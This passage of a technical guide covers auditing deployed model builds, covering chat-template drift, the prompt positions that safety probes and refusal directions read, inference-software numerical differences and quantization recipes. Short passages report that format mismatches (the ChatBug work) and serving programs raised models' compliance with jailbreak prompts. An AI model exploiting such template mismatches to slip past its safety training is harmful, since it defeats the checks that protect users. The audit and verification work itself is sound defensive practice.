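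The tokenizer then converts this string into token numbers, written *t*₁, …, *t*_T in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), and each number selects a fixed vector that enters the first layer. A role marker normally has its own vocabulary entry. If a program does not recognise the marker, it splits the marker up as ordinary text, and the model receives several tokens for brackets and letters instead of one, although the prompt looks the same on screen either way.

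A completely wrong tokenizer is easy to notice because the output is gibberish, but small differences are harder to spot. For example, llama.cpp has its own tokenizer code, which could split a run of spaces differently from the original even with the same vocabulary. Duplicate start tokens are another common problem. Many tokenizers add a start token by default, so if the template has already written one, the prompt begins with two and every later token shifts by one position.

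### One conversation under OpenAI's and Unsloth's templates

OpenAI's gpt-oss models show how much a template can add. In *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, Hugging Face user gentry1337 ran the same conversation through OpenAI's template and the ones in Unsloth's copies of the models. The conversation has a system message, "Let's sing!", followed by four lines of song lyrics that alternate between user and assistant.

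All the templates start with a default system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and the current date (28 August 2025 in this test), and sets reasoning to "medium". They also move "Let's sing!" from the system role to a separate developer role. The rest differs because gpt-oss sorts its output into channels, such as "analysis" for reasoning and "final" for the answer, and the templates label earlier replies differently.

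| Part of the prompt | OpenAI, 20B and 120B | Unsloth 20B | Unsloth 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on which channel tool calls go to | Absent | Present, though the conversation has no tools | Absent |
| Blank line after "Let's sing!" | Present | Absent | Absent |
| "Final" label on the assistant's replies | Present | Absent | Present |

According to gentry1337, Unsloth's documentation explains the differences from OpenAI's template as fixes, but it doesn't explain why Unsloth's two sizes differ from each other. The missing channel labels in the 20B copy look like an error, because the default system message in the same prompt states that every message must include a channel, yet the assistant's replies have none. The blank line matters much less, though it still changes the token numbers.

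More versions have appeared since. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* starts from Unsloth's template, adds fixes from ggml-org (the organisation behind llama.cpp), and prevents crashes when a message has an empty field. Its maker tested it only on llama.cpp. A user could run any of these templates with the same gpt-oss weights.

Even an unchanged template gives different tokens on different days, because it inserts the current date. An auditor who wants to repeat a measurement exactly has to set the date to that of the original run.

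### Which token does a probe read?

In these models, the activation at a token depends on that token and the ones before it, never on later ones. At layer ℓ and position *i*,

*x*ₗ(*i*) = *F*ₗ(*t*₁, …, *tᵢ*).

An extra line in the system message can change the activations at every later token, including those in the user's message. Activations before the first difference stay the same, but default system text comes at the top, so a change there can affect almost every activation in the conversation.

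A change at the end of the prompt has a more direct effect, because many probes and refusal directions use activations from there. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, computes one candidate per layer at each of the last five positions after the user's instruction. The template supplies all the tokens in those positions, which are end-of-turn markers, line breaks and the name of the assistant's role.

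Suppose a template update adds an empty thought block to the end of the prompt: an opening marker, the word "thought", a line break and a closing marker. If each is one token, the token that was at position −1 moves to −5, and positions −4 to −1 hold tokens that the original measurement did not include. A program that applies the audited direction at position −1 will still run without an error, but it will measure the closing marker instead.

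There is good evidence that these positions matter for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the activations there. A linear classifier separated harmful from harmless text far better at the inserted tokens than at the tokens the model generated. The gap appeared in models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Leong, Yin, Wang and Li whose title gives a similar conclusion, that safety mechanisms "tend to be anchored in the template region". This evidence doesn't establish how much a particular probe loses under a different template, but it is a good reason to check the template.

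Behaviour also depends on the template. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) distinguished a "chat mode", in which Llama 2-Chat receives its usual instruction markers, from a "text mode" without them. The experiment fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model separately under five templates, then tested the fine-tuned models under the same template or a different one. The paper's title calls the template's role in keeping such models aligned "crucial". Fogel and colleagues also describe the earlier ChatBug work, in which a mismatch between the trained format and the deployed one led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

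### One setting, four different last tokens

The last token of the prompt can change even when nobody edits the template. A proposal in a Hugging Face discussion of Gemma 4 31B describes how the prompt ends in four situations.

| Situation | What the template adds at the end | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| New question, thinking on | The opening of the model's turn | Line break after "model" |
| New question, thinking off | The opening of the model's turn and an empty thought block | Marker that closes the thought block |
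| After a tool result, thinking on | The opening of a thought block | Line break after "thought" |
| After a tool result, thinking off | Nothing | Marker that closes the tool result |

The proposal treats two of these as defects. When thinking is on and the user asks a new question, the model can write stray text before its reasoning, and the serving program can show that text to the user as part of the answer. When thinking is off, the model can still think after a tool result. The proposed fix would add an open or empty thought block in every case, which would change the last token in both defective cases. Even without the fix, a probe trained on ordinary questions with thinking off reads a different token when the user turns thinking on.

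The template also varies with model size. With thinking off, the 26B and 31B templates add the empty thought block, but the template for the smaller E4B does not, according to another Hugging Face discussion. The user who opened it asked whether Google had forgotten to update the larger models and offered a patch to remove the block, but closed the request after reproducing the fault that prompted it only on E4B. The block is probably deliberate, because Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* warns that the larger models may start a thought even with thinking off and recommends adding an empty one to prevent this. Copying the E4B template into a 31B build therefore removes a safeguard and also moves the last token.

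### Google's July 2026 update to Gemma 4

In July 2026 Google updated Gemma 4 without changing its name. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that people in the community objected and would have preferred a label such as "Gemma 4.1". Google's published scores for the 31B model rose on every test listed. The largest gain was in simulated telecoms customer service, from 52.6% to 62.7%, while the score on a general tool-calling test rose by only 0.4 points.

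The file list in Hugging Face's *gemma-4-31B-it* repository shows that both weight files, the main configuration and the tokenizer's vocabulary file have not changed since release. The chat template and the tokenizer's configuration file are newer. A ten-point gain therefore came from something other than the weights. It may not all have come from the template, because the update also included faster attention code and advice on image settings.

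The description of the template change on Hugging Face lists several corrections. The old template wrote "None", Python's word for a missing value, where the model should have received "null". It also produced unbalanced opening and closing turn markers when a conversation had two assistant messages in a row. The new template also accepts OpenAI's names for image and audio inputs and no longer crashes on an empty conversation.

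Programs that follow OpenAI's conventions often store a tool call's arguments as one JSON string, but Gemma 4 has its own notation, with a special token around each text value. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a template that puts the JSON string inside Gemma's braces produces text that is valid in neither notation. The model may imitate that text in its next call, and the malformed calls can then build up into a loop. Google's new template stops with an error when it receives such a string.

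One change is harder to classify. By default, the new template keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt through a chain of tool calls. This fits Google's documented instructions to remove old thoughts between ordinary turns but never between the tool calls of a single turn. But *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, a report on the 31B model's page, warns that putting earlier reasoning back into the prompt may make the model repeat itself word for word. The problem doesn't occur in single-turn chat, so the usual single-turn benchmarks would miss it. Google intended the template to keep this reasoning, but whether that is an improvement for every use is still disputed.

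### Old templates in GGUF copies

Google's correction did not automatically reach existing GGUF files, because each contains its own copy of the template. The account danielhanchen (2026), which maintains Unsloth's conversions, added the official update to the 31B repository on 18 July and to the 12B repository on 24 July. Anyone who had downloaded a 31B file earlier that month kept the old template, even if they updated llama.cpp, until they downloaded the file again or supplied a new template.

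Both of Unsloth's repositories changed, and the 31B log has an earlier entry for a "New Gemma chat template update by Google". In *fix*, Snider Cladius Maximus brought an earlier Google fix into a derivative model, adding 121 lines to the template and removing 40. In *Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*, another developer, bmbrowning, opened a request to copy Google's template into a separate version of the 26B model, then found that a colleague's request already covered it. Each of these updates depended on someone noticing that Google had changed a file.

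Unsloth's July updates were corrections, and the older GGUF files were accurate copies when they were made. A mismatch of this kind usually means that one template has not been updated yet, so comparing the two templates' dates is a quick first check.

### When Ollama doesn't use the template in the file

A GGUF can contain the correct chat template without the runtime using it. In the 2026 forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user looked into why several models behaved oddly in Ollama. One of them, bartowski's GGUF of Gemma 4 26B, contained Google's long template, but Ollama was using a much shorter one.

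Ollama had downloaded the model through a Hugging Face service that supplies the template separately. That template was 159 bytes long, whereas Google's template for the 31B model is 18.7 kB. The short template includes a system message, a user message and an answer, but has no thinking switch and no way to describe a tool or return a tool's result. It writes a start token only if there is a system message, so a conversation without a system message gets a start token only if the program adds it. If the program always adds a start token, a conversation with a system message gets two.

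This error was probably not bartowski's, since the user saw the same problem with files from other large converters. Someone in the thread suggested that it arose when Hugging Face chose or converted a template for Ollama, which uses the Go template language instead of Jinja2. That fits the evidence, though nobody from Hugging Face confirmed it in the thread. The copy of Gemma 4 in Ollama's own library doesn't use the short template, because Ollama formats those prompts with code written for the model.

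In an audit of the 26B model with thinking off, Google's template ends the prompt with the marker that closes an empty thought block, and the short template ends it with the line break after "model". The last token that the auditor measured doesn't occur anywhere in the user's prompt.

Launch options can cause the same kind of mismatch. vLLM's guide recommends starting Gemma 4 with a template file that comes with vLLM and is meant to improve tool use. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user of version 0.20.0 reported that the model stopped reasoning during tool calls with this file and started again without it. An automated reply in the thread called this a known bug with a later patch.

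A redistributor can also change a model's behaviour by editing the template, without changing the weights. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files in April 2026, so an auditor can't assume that a template is standard just because the model is well known.

### Comparing the token numbers

The most direct check is to put a fixed set of conversations through both builds and compare the numbers that come out. The set has to go well beyond a greeting. The reply in the Ollama thread estimates that the short Gemma template might pass only the first one or two of its ten suggested tests. A reasonable set, drawing on that list and the one in *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, would include:

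- a one-line question, with and without a system message;
- a conversation of several turns, including two assistant messages in a row;
- the same question under each reasoning setting;
- a tool description, a call, its result and a second call, with arguments that include a null, a decimal and a string full of quotes, colons and braces;
- an assistant message that contains both text and a tool call;
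- accented letters in both of their Unicode forms, emoji, tabs, repeated spaces and an empty message.

The auditor should save the inputs as structured messages, fix the date and the reasoning setting, and run the messages through the audited build's template and tokenizer. The deployed build's token IDs should come from the running server, because deriving them from its template file would have missed the Ollama problem. vLLM's server can return the token IDs for a conversation without generating an answer. With other programs, the auditor may need to log the input just before it reaches the model.

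For each conversation, the two lists match only if they have the same length and the same number in every position. If they don't, the auditor should find the first position *k* where they differ and convert a few tokens on either side back into text. This usually shows the cause at once. If the weights and computation are the same, every activation before position *k* is also the same in both builds, so measurements taken there still hold for that conversation.

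Images need a separate comparison because two builds can produce identical token IDs and still process an image differently. In Gemma 4, the token list contains only a placeholder for each image, which the program later replaces with vectors computed from the image.

A matching file hash doesn't show that the server uses the template in the file. In the Ollama case, the GGUF could have matched a trusted copy byte for byte while the model received prompts formatted with a different template. A hash also changes after harmless edits, such as adding a comment to the template.

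Comparing token IDs covers only the conversations in the test set. A chat template is a program with many branches, so two templates can produce the same tokens for fifty conversations and different tokens for the next. If the template texts have the same hash, they contain the same branches, including those that no test reached. The auditor therefore needs to hash the template that the server actually uses, and also compare token IDs to check that the server applies it in the same way. If the hashes differ, somebody has to read the changed lines and write a test for each branch they affect.

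### If the deployed template is the corrected one

Sometimes the deployed build is right and the audit used the faulty template. This is likely if the auditor examined Gemma 4 in May 2026 and the user installed it in August. The user has no good reason to go back to the old template, so the auditor has to update the audit to the new one.

The old results remain correct for the prompts they were measured on, but the user's build may no longer produce those prompts. A refusal direction estimated from badly formatted tool conversations could partly reflect the model's response to the bad formatting. A probe for deception in long tool-using sessions might never have received the earlier reasoning that the new template keeps. The size of such effects is hard to guess from the size of the edit, and Google's telecoms score suggests they can be large.

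The auditor may not have to repeat the whole audit. Running its prompts through the old and new templates shows which ones now have different token IDs. If a prompt's IDs are unchanged, its results carry over exactly, provided that the weights and the computation are also the same. Most of the July corrections concern tool calls and unusual message sequences, so many single-turn questions probably keep the same IDs. For prompts whose IDs changed, the auditor should re-estimate directions, retrain probes and choose the token position again, all under the new template. It is also worth testing the old probe on prompts in the new template, because users who saved it from the original audit may still be running it.

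## Does the software that runs the model change its computation?

A weights file contains numbers, and each program that loads it supplies its own code for the arithmetic. An auditor who has matched the weights and the token numbers can therefore still get activations that differ from the deployed build's. The differences are usually tiny, but some programs have bugs or apply settings that the user never chose. The auditor's own tools can also rewrite the weights before the first measurement.

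### What TransformerLens does to the weights

TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and editing a model's activations. Until 2026, its normal loading function copied the published weights into the library's own transformer code and changed those weights to make analysis easier.

One of these changes is folding. Before each block of computation, a transformer normalizes the list *x* that passes from layer to layer. In LayerNorm, the older method, the model subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives *x̂*. It then multiplies by trained scales γ and adds trained biases β. If the next layer has weights *W* and bias *b*, it computes

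*W*(γ ⊙ *x̂* + β) + *b* = (*W* diag(γ)) *x̂* + (*W*β + *b*),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. TransformerLens stores the two brackets on the right as the layer's new weights and bias, so the normalization step has no trained numbers left.

TransformerLens also centres the weights that write to *x* by subtracting their mean. This shifts every entry of *x* by the same amount, which has no effect on later layers because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of *x* anyway. The library also centres the unembedding, the final matrix, which turns *x* into a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them.

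In exact arithmetic, these steps leave the output probabilities unchanged only if they suit the model's architecture. Llama, Qwen and most other recent models use RMSNorm, which rescales *x* without subtracting its mean, so the mean affects later layers and removing it would change the output. Folding can also centre the weights that read the normalized *x*, an option that users should turn off for RMSNorm models, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. Centring the unembedding is also unsafe for Gemma 2, which applies a nonlinear function to its logits before the softmax.

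A probe can give a different score on the processed model even when the output probabilities match the original's. Centring changes the activation *x* to *x* − *m***1**, where *m* is the mean of *x*'s entries and **1** is a vector of ones. This subtracts *m* times the sum of *w*'s entries from the probe's score, *w*·*x* + *b*. Unless that sum is zero, a probe trained on the processed model will be miscalibrated on the original. In an RMSNorm model without centring, *x* stays the same, but the values just after each normalization are no longer multiplied by the scales γ.

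TransformerLens 3.0 changed the library's defaults. It keeps Hugging Face's own code for each model and adds a common interface around it (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It also leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that logits will not match Hugging Face's after that call. The old loading function still works, so an audit report has to give the loading function and settings as well as the library's version.

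The report should also give the number format. The new loader uses 32 bits by default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. The weights keep their values, but each intermediate result has 24 significant binary digits, compared with eight on a bf16 server, so the audit's activations are more precise than the ones the user's model produces.

### Hooking the original code

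NNsight, another library, has always attached to Hugging Face's implementation instead of replacing it. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that this avoids the numerical mismatch that comes with rewriting a model. However, it exposes researchers to changes in Hugging Face's code. From version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers returned their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Older analysis code took the first item of the tuple, so the same line now selected the first conversation in the batch. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments.

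Dumas's library, nnterp, adds uniform layer names to NNsight and runs tests whenever it loads a model. The tests check the shapes of the activations and whether an intervention changes the output. They caught the 4.54 problem on the first day.

### Why the order of addition matters

Even correct programs disagree slightly, because a computer rounds after each floating-point operation. Take the bf16 numbers 256, 1 and 1. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again:

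(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Most programs reduce the problem by adding at 32 bits and rounding the total to 16. Adding the same numbers in a different order can still put the total on the other side of a rounding boundary, and the 16-bit results then differ by up to 0.8%. Each activation is a sum of thousands of products, and later layers use the result as input.

The order of additions depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the graphics processor (GPU). vLLM's attention kernel and FlashAttention-2, a common alternative, add up part of the softmax in different orders, according to *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025). The number of GPUs also matters because, when a server splits a layer across several, each adds up its own share before the server combines the totals. Moving from two GPUs to four therefore regroups the sum.

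Batch size is the least visible cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and many kernels split their sums differently depending on the number of requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, but on a busy server the same prompt can give different answers because the number of other requests varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token.

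### How large are the differences between runs?

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran three models in vLLM under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, with the random seed fixed. On competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers to every problem, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 9.6 different answers per problem. The probabilities of the top five tokens varied much less. The largest difference at each position averaged 0.010 for Qwen and 0.026 for Llama. One switch between two nearly tied tokens is enough to change a long answer, so comparing generated text greatly exaggerates the difference in computation.

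Higher numerical precision makes results more reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found nearly perfect reproducibility at 32 bits, moderate variation in fp16 and substantial instability in bf16. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that fp16 greatly reduced the gap between the training and inference programs. But converting a bf16 model to fp16 would alter some of its smallest weights.

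An operator can remove the variation, but doing so reduces the server's performance. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, reports that turning off batching severely reduces a server's capacity. Thinking Machines instead wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that builds on them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, such kernels made Qwen3-8B 10–33% slower to respond, and the model still gave different answers on different numbers of GPUs. When they added their own kernels, which also fix the order across GPUs, the model gave one answer per problem, with a total slowdown of 22–63%.

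Determinism makes a server consistent with itself. It doesn't make the server agree with the audit program unless both use the same kernels.

### Differences between programs

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in Transformers and in five serving programs. They used the same GPU and 16-bit weights throughout, applied the chat template themselves and processed one request at a time. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Most gaps were far smaller. Qwen3 4B's scores on the same problems were all within 0.4 points of each other.

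Pape and colleagues then removed suspected causes one at a time. Some of their results for the DeepSeek model are below. GPQA has 198 hard science questions, so 3.54 points is seven questions.

| Cause | Program | Score change when removed | Effect on activations for a fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra start token | Ollama | +7.35 on GSM8K | Changes them, because the input changes |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | Ollama | +11.67 on GSM8K | None |
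| Reuse of stored results for repeated prompt text | Ollama | +3.54 on GPQA | Small rounding differences |
| Arbitrary choice between tied tokens | LMDeploy | −3.54 on GPQA | None |

The two largest effects came from defaults that an operator can change. After the model has computed its scores for the next token, the repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It can therefore ruin a chain of reasoning without changing the model's activations on a given text. An auditor who saw only the 16.6-point gap might conclude that Ollama was running damaged weights.

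The choice of program also changed the DeepSeek model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues did not break that figure down by cause, so the same defaults may account for much of it.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared inference programs on three small models in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*. vLLM's scores nearly matched Hugging Face's for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B but differed by an average of 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The team attributes the Qwen difference to vLLM's attention kernel, but the evidence is weak. Qwen2.5's published settings include a repetition penalty that one program may apply and another ignore, and the temperature-zero test did not hold the penalty constant.

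Reinforcement learning provides better evidence on the computation itself, because developers generate answers in one program and train on them in another. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that vLLM and a training program gave to the same tokens when using the same weights. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. When both programs used the same model code and fixed-order kernels, the difference fell to zero.

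### Compressed attention caches and implementation bugs

To generate each new token, a model uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from every earlier token in every attention layer. The server stores them in a cache to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the cache takes 128 KiB per token, or 4 GiB for a conversation of 32,768 tokens. Many operators halve this by storing the cache at 8 bits. The weight files still match the audited ones exactly, but whenever the model uses the cache, it computes with rounded keys and values.

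Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how far the effect of an 8-bit cache stands out from ordinary noise. They compared runs that used an 8-bit cache with runs of the same weights on different GPUs and in different programs. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, they could reliably detect the compressed cache from 1,000 to 5,000 output tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing from vLLM to Hugging Face's code produced differences about as large as compressing the cache did. An auditor who uses one program to check a server running the other would see a gap of that size even if the operator had compressed nothing.

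Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B are especially sensitive to rounding differences, because a small one can send a token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends skipping weight processing or using higher precision for such models.

New architectures bring a further risk because a serving program needs code for each one, and that code can be wrong. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes a fault with Baichuan2. Version 5 of Transformers creates empty placeholders for the model's tables for encoding token positions, but the checkpoint doesn't contain those tables, so TransformerLens has to calculate them itself. In a case like this, every hash could match even though the tables were missing. Bugs can also last for weeks on large services. Karvonen and colleagues cite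 one at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and led to Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

### Running the same weights as a control

To find out how much of a difference comes from the weights, the auditor has to measure how much the software causes when the weights are the same. The inputs should be fixed lists of token IDs that include complete answers, because if each program writes its own answer, the inputs stop matching at the first token that differs.

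1. Run the audited weights twice in the audit program with the same settings. The results should be identical or very nearly so.
2. Run the audited weights several times in the deployment program, over the batch sizes and numbers of GPUs that the operator uses.
3. Compare the audit program's results with the deployment program's. The weights are still the same, so this gap belongs to the software.
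4. Run the deployed weights in the deployment program and compare them with the runs in step 2.

At each layer ℓ and token position *i*, the auditor can compute the relative difference

*d*ₗ(*i*) = ‖*x*ₗ(*i*) − *x*′ₗ(*i*)‖ / ‖*x*ₗ(*i*)‖,

and at the output, the difference in log-probability for the next token in the text. Averages can hide rare large gaps like the ones between vLLM and the training program, so the auditor should also record a high percentile and the maximum. For a mixture-of-experts model, it helps to log which experts each token used.

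Suppose that at layer 14 the 99th percentile of *d* is 0.3% between repeated runs in vLLM, 0.8% between vLLM and the audit program, and 5% between the deployed and audited weights in vLLM. The deployed weights have clearly changed the activations. If the last figure were 0.3%, this comparison would show no effect from the weights. An auditor who skipped step 4 and compared the deployed model directly with the original audit would need to see a difference well above 0.8% before attributing it to the weights.

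Pape and colleagues found that the differences between programs came from small errors that built up gradually across layers, with no single layer responsible. A jump in the difference at one layer in step 3 therefore suggests a bug or a mismatched setting. An auditor using TransformerLens should first rule out weight processing as the cause by loading the model without it.

For a GGUF build, the auditor can convert the audited weights to an unquantized GGUF and run it and the build in the same version of llama.cpp. Reading activations can disturb the measurement. In vLLM, it usually requires turning off CUDA graphs, a feature that replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, and Pape and colleagues found that this changed GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points. Steps 2 and 4 should use the same setting, and the auditor should also check the output probabilities under the operator's normal setting.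 This baseline covers only the effects of the software, not the sampling error in a refusal direction estimated from a limited set of prompts.

### If the auditor can only send queries

When a hosting company doesn't share its model files, statistical tests on the outputs can still detect some substitutions. Karvonen and colleagues replayed a provider's tokens through a trusted copy of the model and could detect 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, provided they knew the random seed or used temperature zero. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) doesn't need the seed and can detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9b. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitors for later changes using prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a service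 returns, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter provided them. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored close to their originals. None of these tests can establish that the weights are identical. A provider could send some requests to another model, and a small change might not show up on the prompts tested. Even a perfect match on every possible prompt wouldn't prove that the weights are the same, because centring a model's unembedding changes the weights without changing any output probability.

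## How can a quantized, merged or adapted build be traced to the audited checkpoint?

Once quantization, a merge or an adapter has changed the weights, hashes can't link the build directly to the audited checkpoint. An auditor who has the deployed files can repeat the maker's steps and check whether they produce the same weights. If nobody recorded the steps, the auditor can compare the build's weights numerically with the checkpoint's, which usually identifies the parent but doesn't show what else was done to the model.

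### How rounding changes a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with a whole number times a step size shared by a group of weights. Four bits give 16 codes, enough for the whole numbers from −8 to 7. For example, a group might contain the weights 0.42, −0.10, 0.03 and −0.70. The largest magnitude is 0.70, so a step of 0.70/7 = 0.1 covers the group. Dividing by the step and rounding gives the codes 4, −1, 0 and −7. To run the model, the program multiplies each code by 0.1 and gets 0.4, −0.1, 0 and −0.7. The file contains only the codes and the step, so nobody can recover the original 0.42 from it.

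If the group also contains a weight of 2.1, the step has to grow to 2.1/7 = 0.3.

| Original weight | Rounded with step 0.1 | Rounded with step 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| −0.10 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 2.10 | (not in the group) | 2.1 |

The outlier is reproduced exactly, but three of the other four weights are now less accurate. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that rounding errors are spread evenly over one step, so their variance is the step squared divided by 12. Tripling the step therefore multiplies the variance by nine. An extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

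An outlier affects only its own group, so smaller groups leave fewer weights affected, but the file has to store more step sizes. The older GGUF formats use groups of 32 weights. In Q8_0, each group has one 16-bit step size, which adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 8.5. The newer "K" formats divide blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and save space by quantizing the groups' step sizes too.

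### What Q4_K_M stands for

Q4_K_M is a recipe that gives different tensors different formats, following rules in llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*. In a typical model with 32 layers, most matrices get the 4-bit format Q4_K. The matrix that produces the final token scores gets the 6-bit format Q6_K. The attention value matrix and the last matrix of each feed-forward block, which are sensitive to rounding, also get Q6_K, but only in 16 of the layers: the first four, the last four and every third one in between. The small normalization tensors are not quantized.

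These rules explain why Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight in Q4_K_M. Q4_K takes 4.5 bits per weight and Q6_K about 6.56, and about 19% of the model's weights are in the 6-bit tensors. The calculated average matches the measured figure in llama.cpp's *quantize*, the guide to the conversion tool. Kurt's estimate of about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M fits only the main format, Q4_K.

The rules also depend on the model. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, attention value weights that would otherwise be stored in 4 bits get 5, and in a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts they get 8. An auditor therefore can't work out the formats from the label without knowing the architecture, but can easily check them in the GGUF header, which lists the format of every tensor.

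### Using sample text to choose the rounding

A layer multiplies each weight by an input, so errors in some weights affect the output more than errors in others. If the input for the weight 2.1 is nearly always zero, an error in that weight hardly changes the output, and a smaller step that suits the other four weights might be the better choice. To find out which inputs are large, a converter runs the model on calibration text, a sample of ordinary writing or code.

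GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it uses the sample to adjust the columns it hasn't yet rounded so that they cancel as much of the output error as possible. The final codes may therefore not be the ones nearest to the original weights.

AWQ reduces the rounding error in weights that receive large inputs by multiplying those weights by a factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. With a rounding step of 0.3, a weight of 0.42 rounds to 0.3. If AWQ doubles the weight first, 0.84 rounds to 0.9, and halving the input makes that equivalent to 0.45, so the error falls from 0.12 to 0.03. AWQ usually builds the division into the preceding layer's weights, so an auditor has to undo the factors before comparing an AWQ file with its source.

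When quantizing a model to GGUF, llama.cpp can use an importance matrix, which holds one number for each input of each weight matrix and makes errors on large inputs count more. According to Qwen's guide to llama.cpp, users can also import scaling factors from AWQ.

### Why two files labelled Q4_K_M can differ

Two people can convert the same checkpoint to Q4_K_M and get different weights for several reasons.

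- They used different importance matrices, or only one of them used any. llama.cpp's guide highly recommends one, but Q4_K_M doesn't require it.
- One of them overrode the recipe. The tool has options to choose the format of any tensor, to put every tensor in the same format, to leave the output matrix unquantized and even to remove layers.
- They used different versions of llama.cpp. An older copy of the same guide accompanies a change that restored the intended mix of formats for mixture-of-experts models, so the same label gave different results before and after it.
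- They started from different files. The converter's 16-bit output may be fp16 or bf16, and a few small weights differ between the two. With a special option, the tool will also requantize a file that is already quantized, which the guide warns can severely reduce quality.

The file-type field in the output file doesn't record format overrides for individual tensors. llama.cpp sets this field to the quantization recipe the user requested, even if the user changed the format of half the tensors.

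Quantizations of the same model can differ even in their number of layers. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight quantizations of Qwen3.8-27B from a single Unsloth repository. Seven have 65 layers and 27.32 billion weights, while the smallest, IQ2_XXS, has 64 layers and 26.90 billion weights. The auditor should therefore compare the lists of tensors before comparing any weights.

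### Repeating the conversion

To repeat a conversion, the auditor needs the source repository and commit, the llama.cpp version, the format of the intermediate 16-bit or 32-bit GGUF, the recipe with every option, and the importance matrix if one was used. Kurt's study gives nearly all of these details. It made 13 quantizations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a single fp16 file with llama.cpp build b7600, changed only the recipe name between runs, and published the results. Adding the source commit and a hash of the fp16 file would let anyone repeat the work.

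The importance matrix is the item most likely to be missing. According to llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp*, a GGUF file has metadata fields for the names of the matrix file and the calibration dataset. These names help the auditor ask for the right file, but they don't include the matrix's values. Recomputing the matrix from the same text is second best, because it requires running the model, which can give slightly different results on different graphics processors and program versions.

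The auditor then converts the source to an unquantized GGUF, quantizes that, and compares the result with the deployed file. If the file hashes match, the deployed file is a known transformation of the audited checkpoint, the third degree of match. If they don't, the auditor should compare the tensors separately, since the difference may be only in the metadata that llama.cpp copies from the input file.

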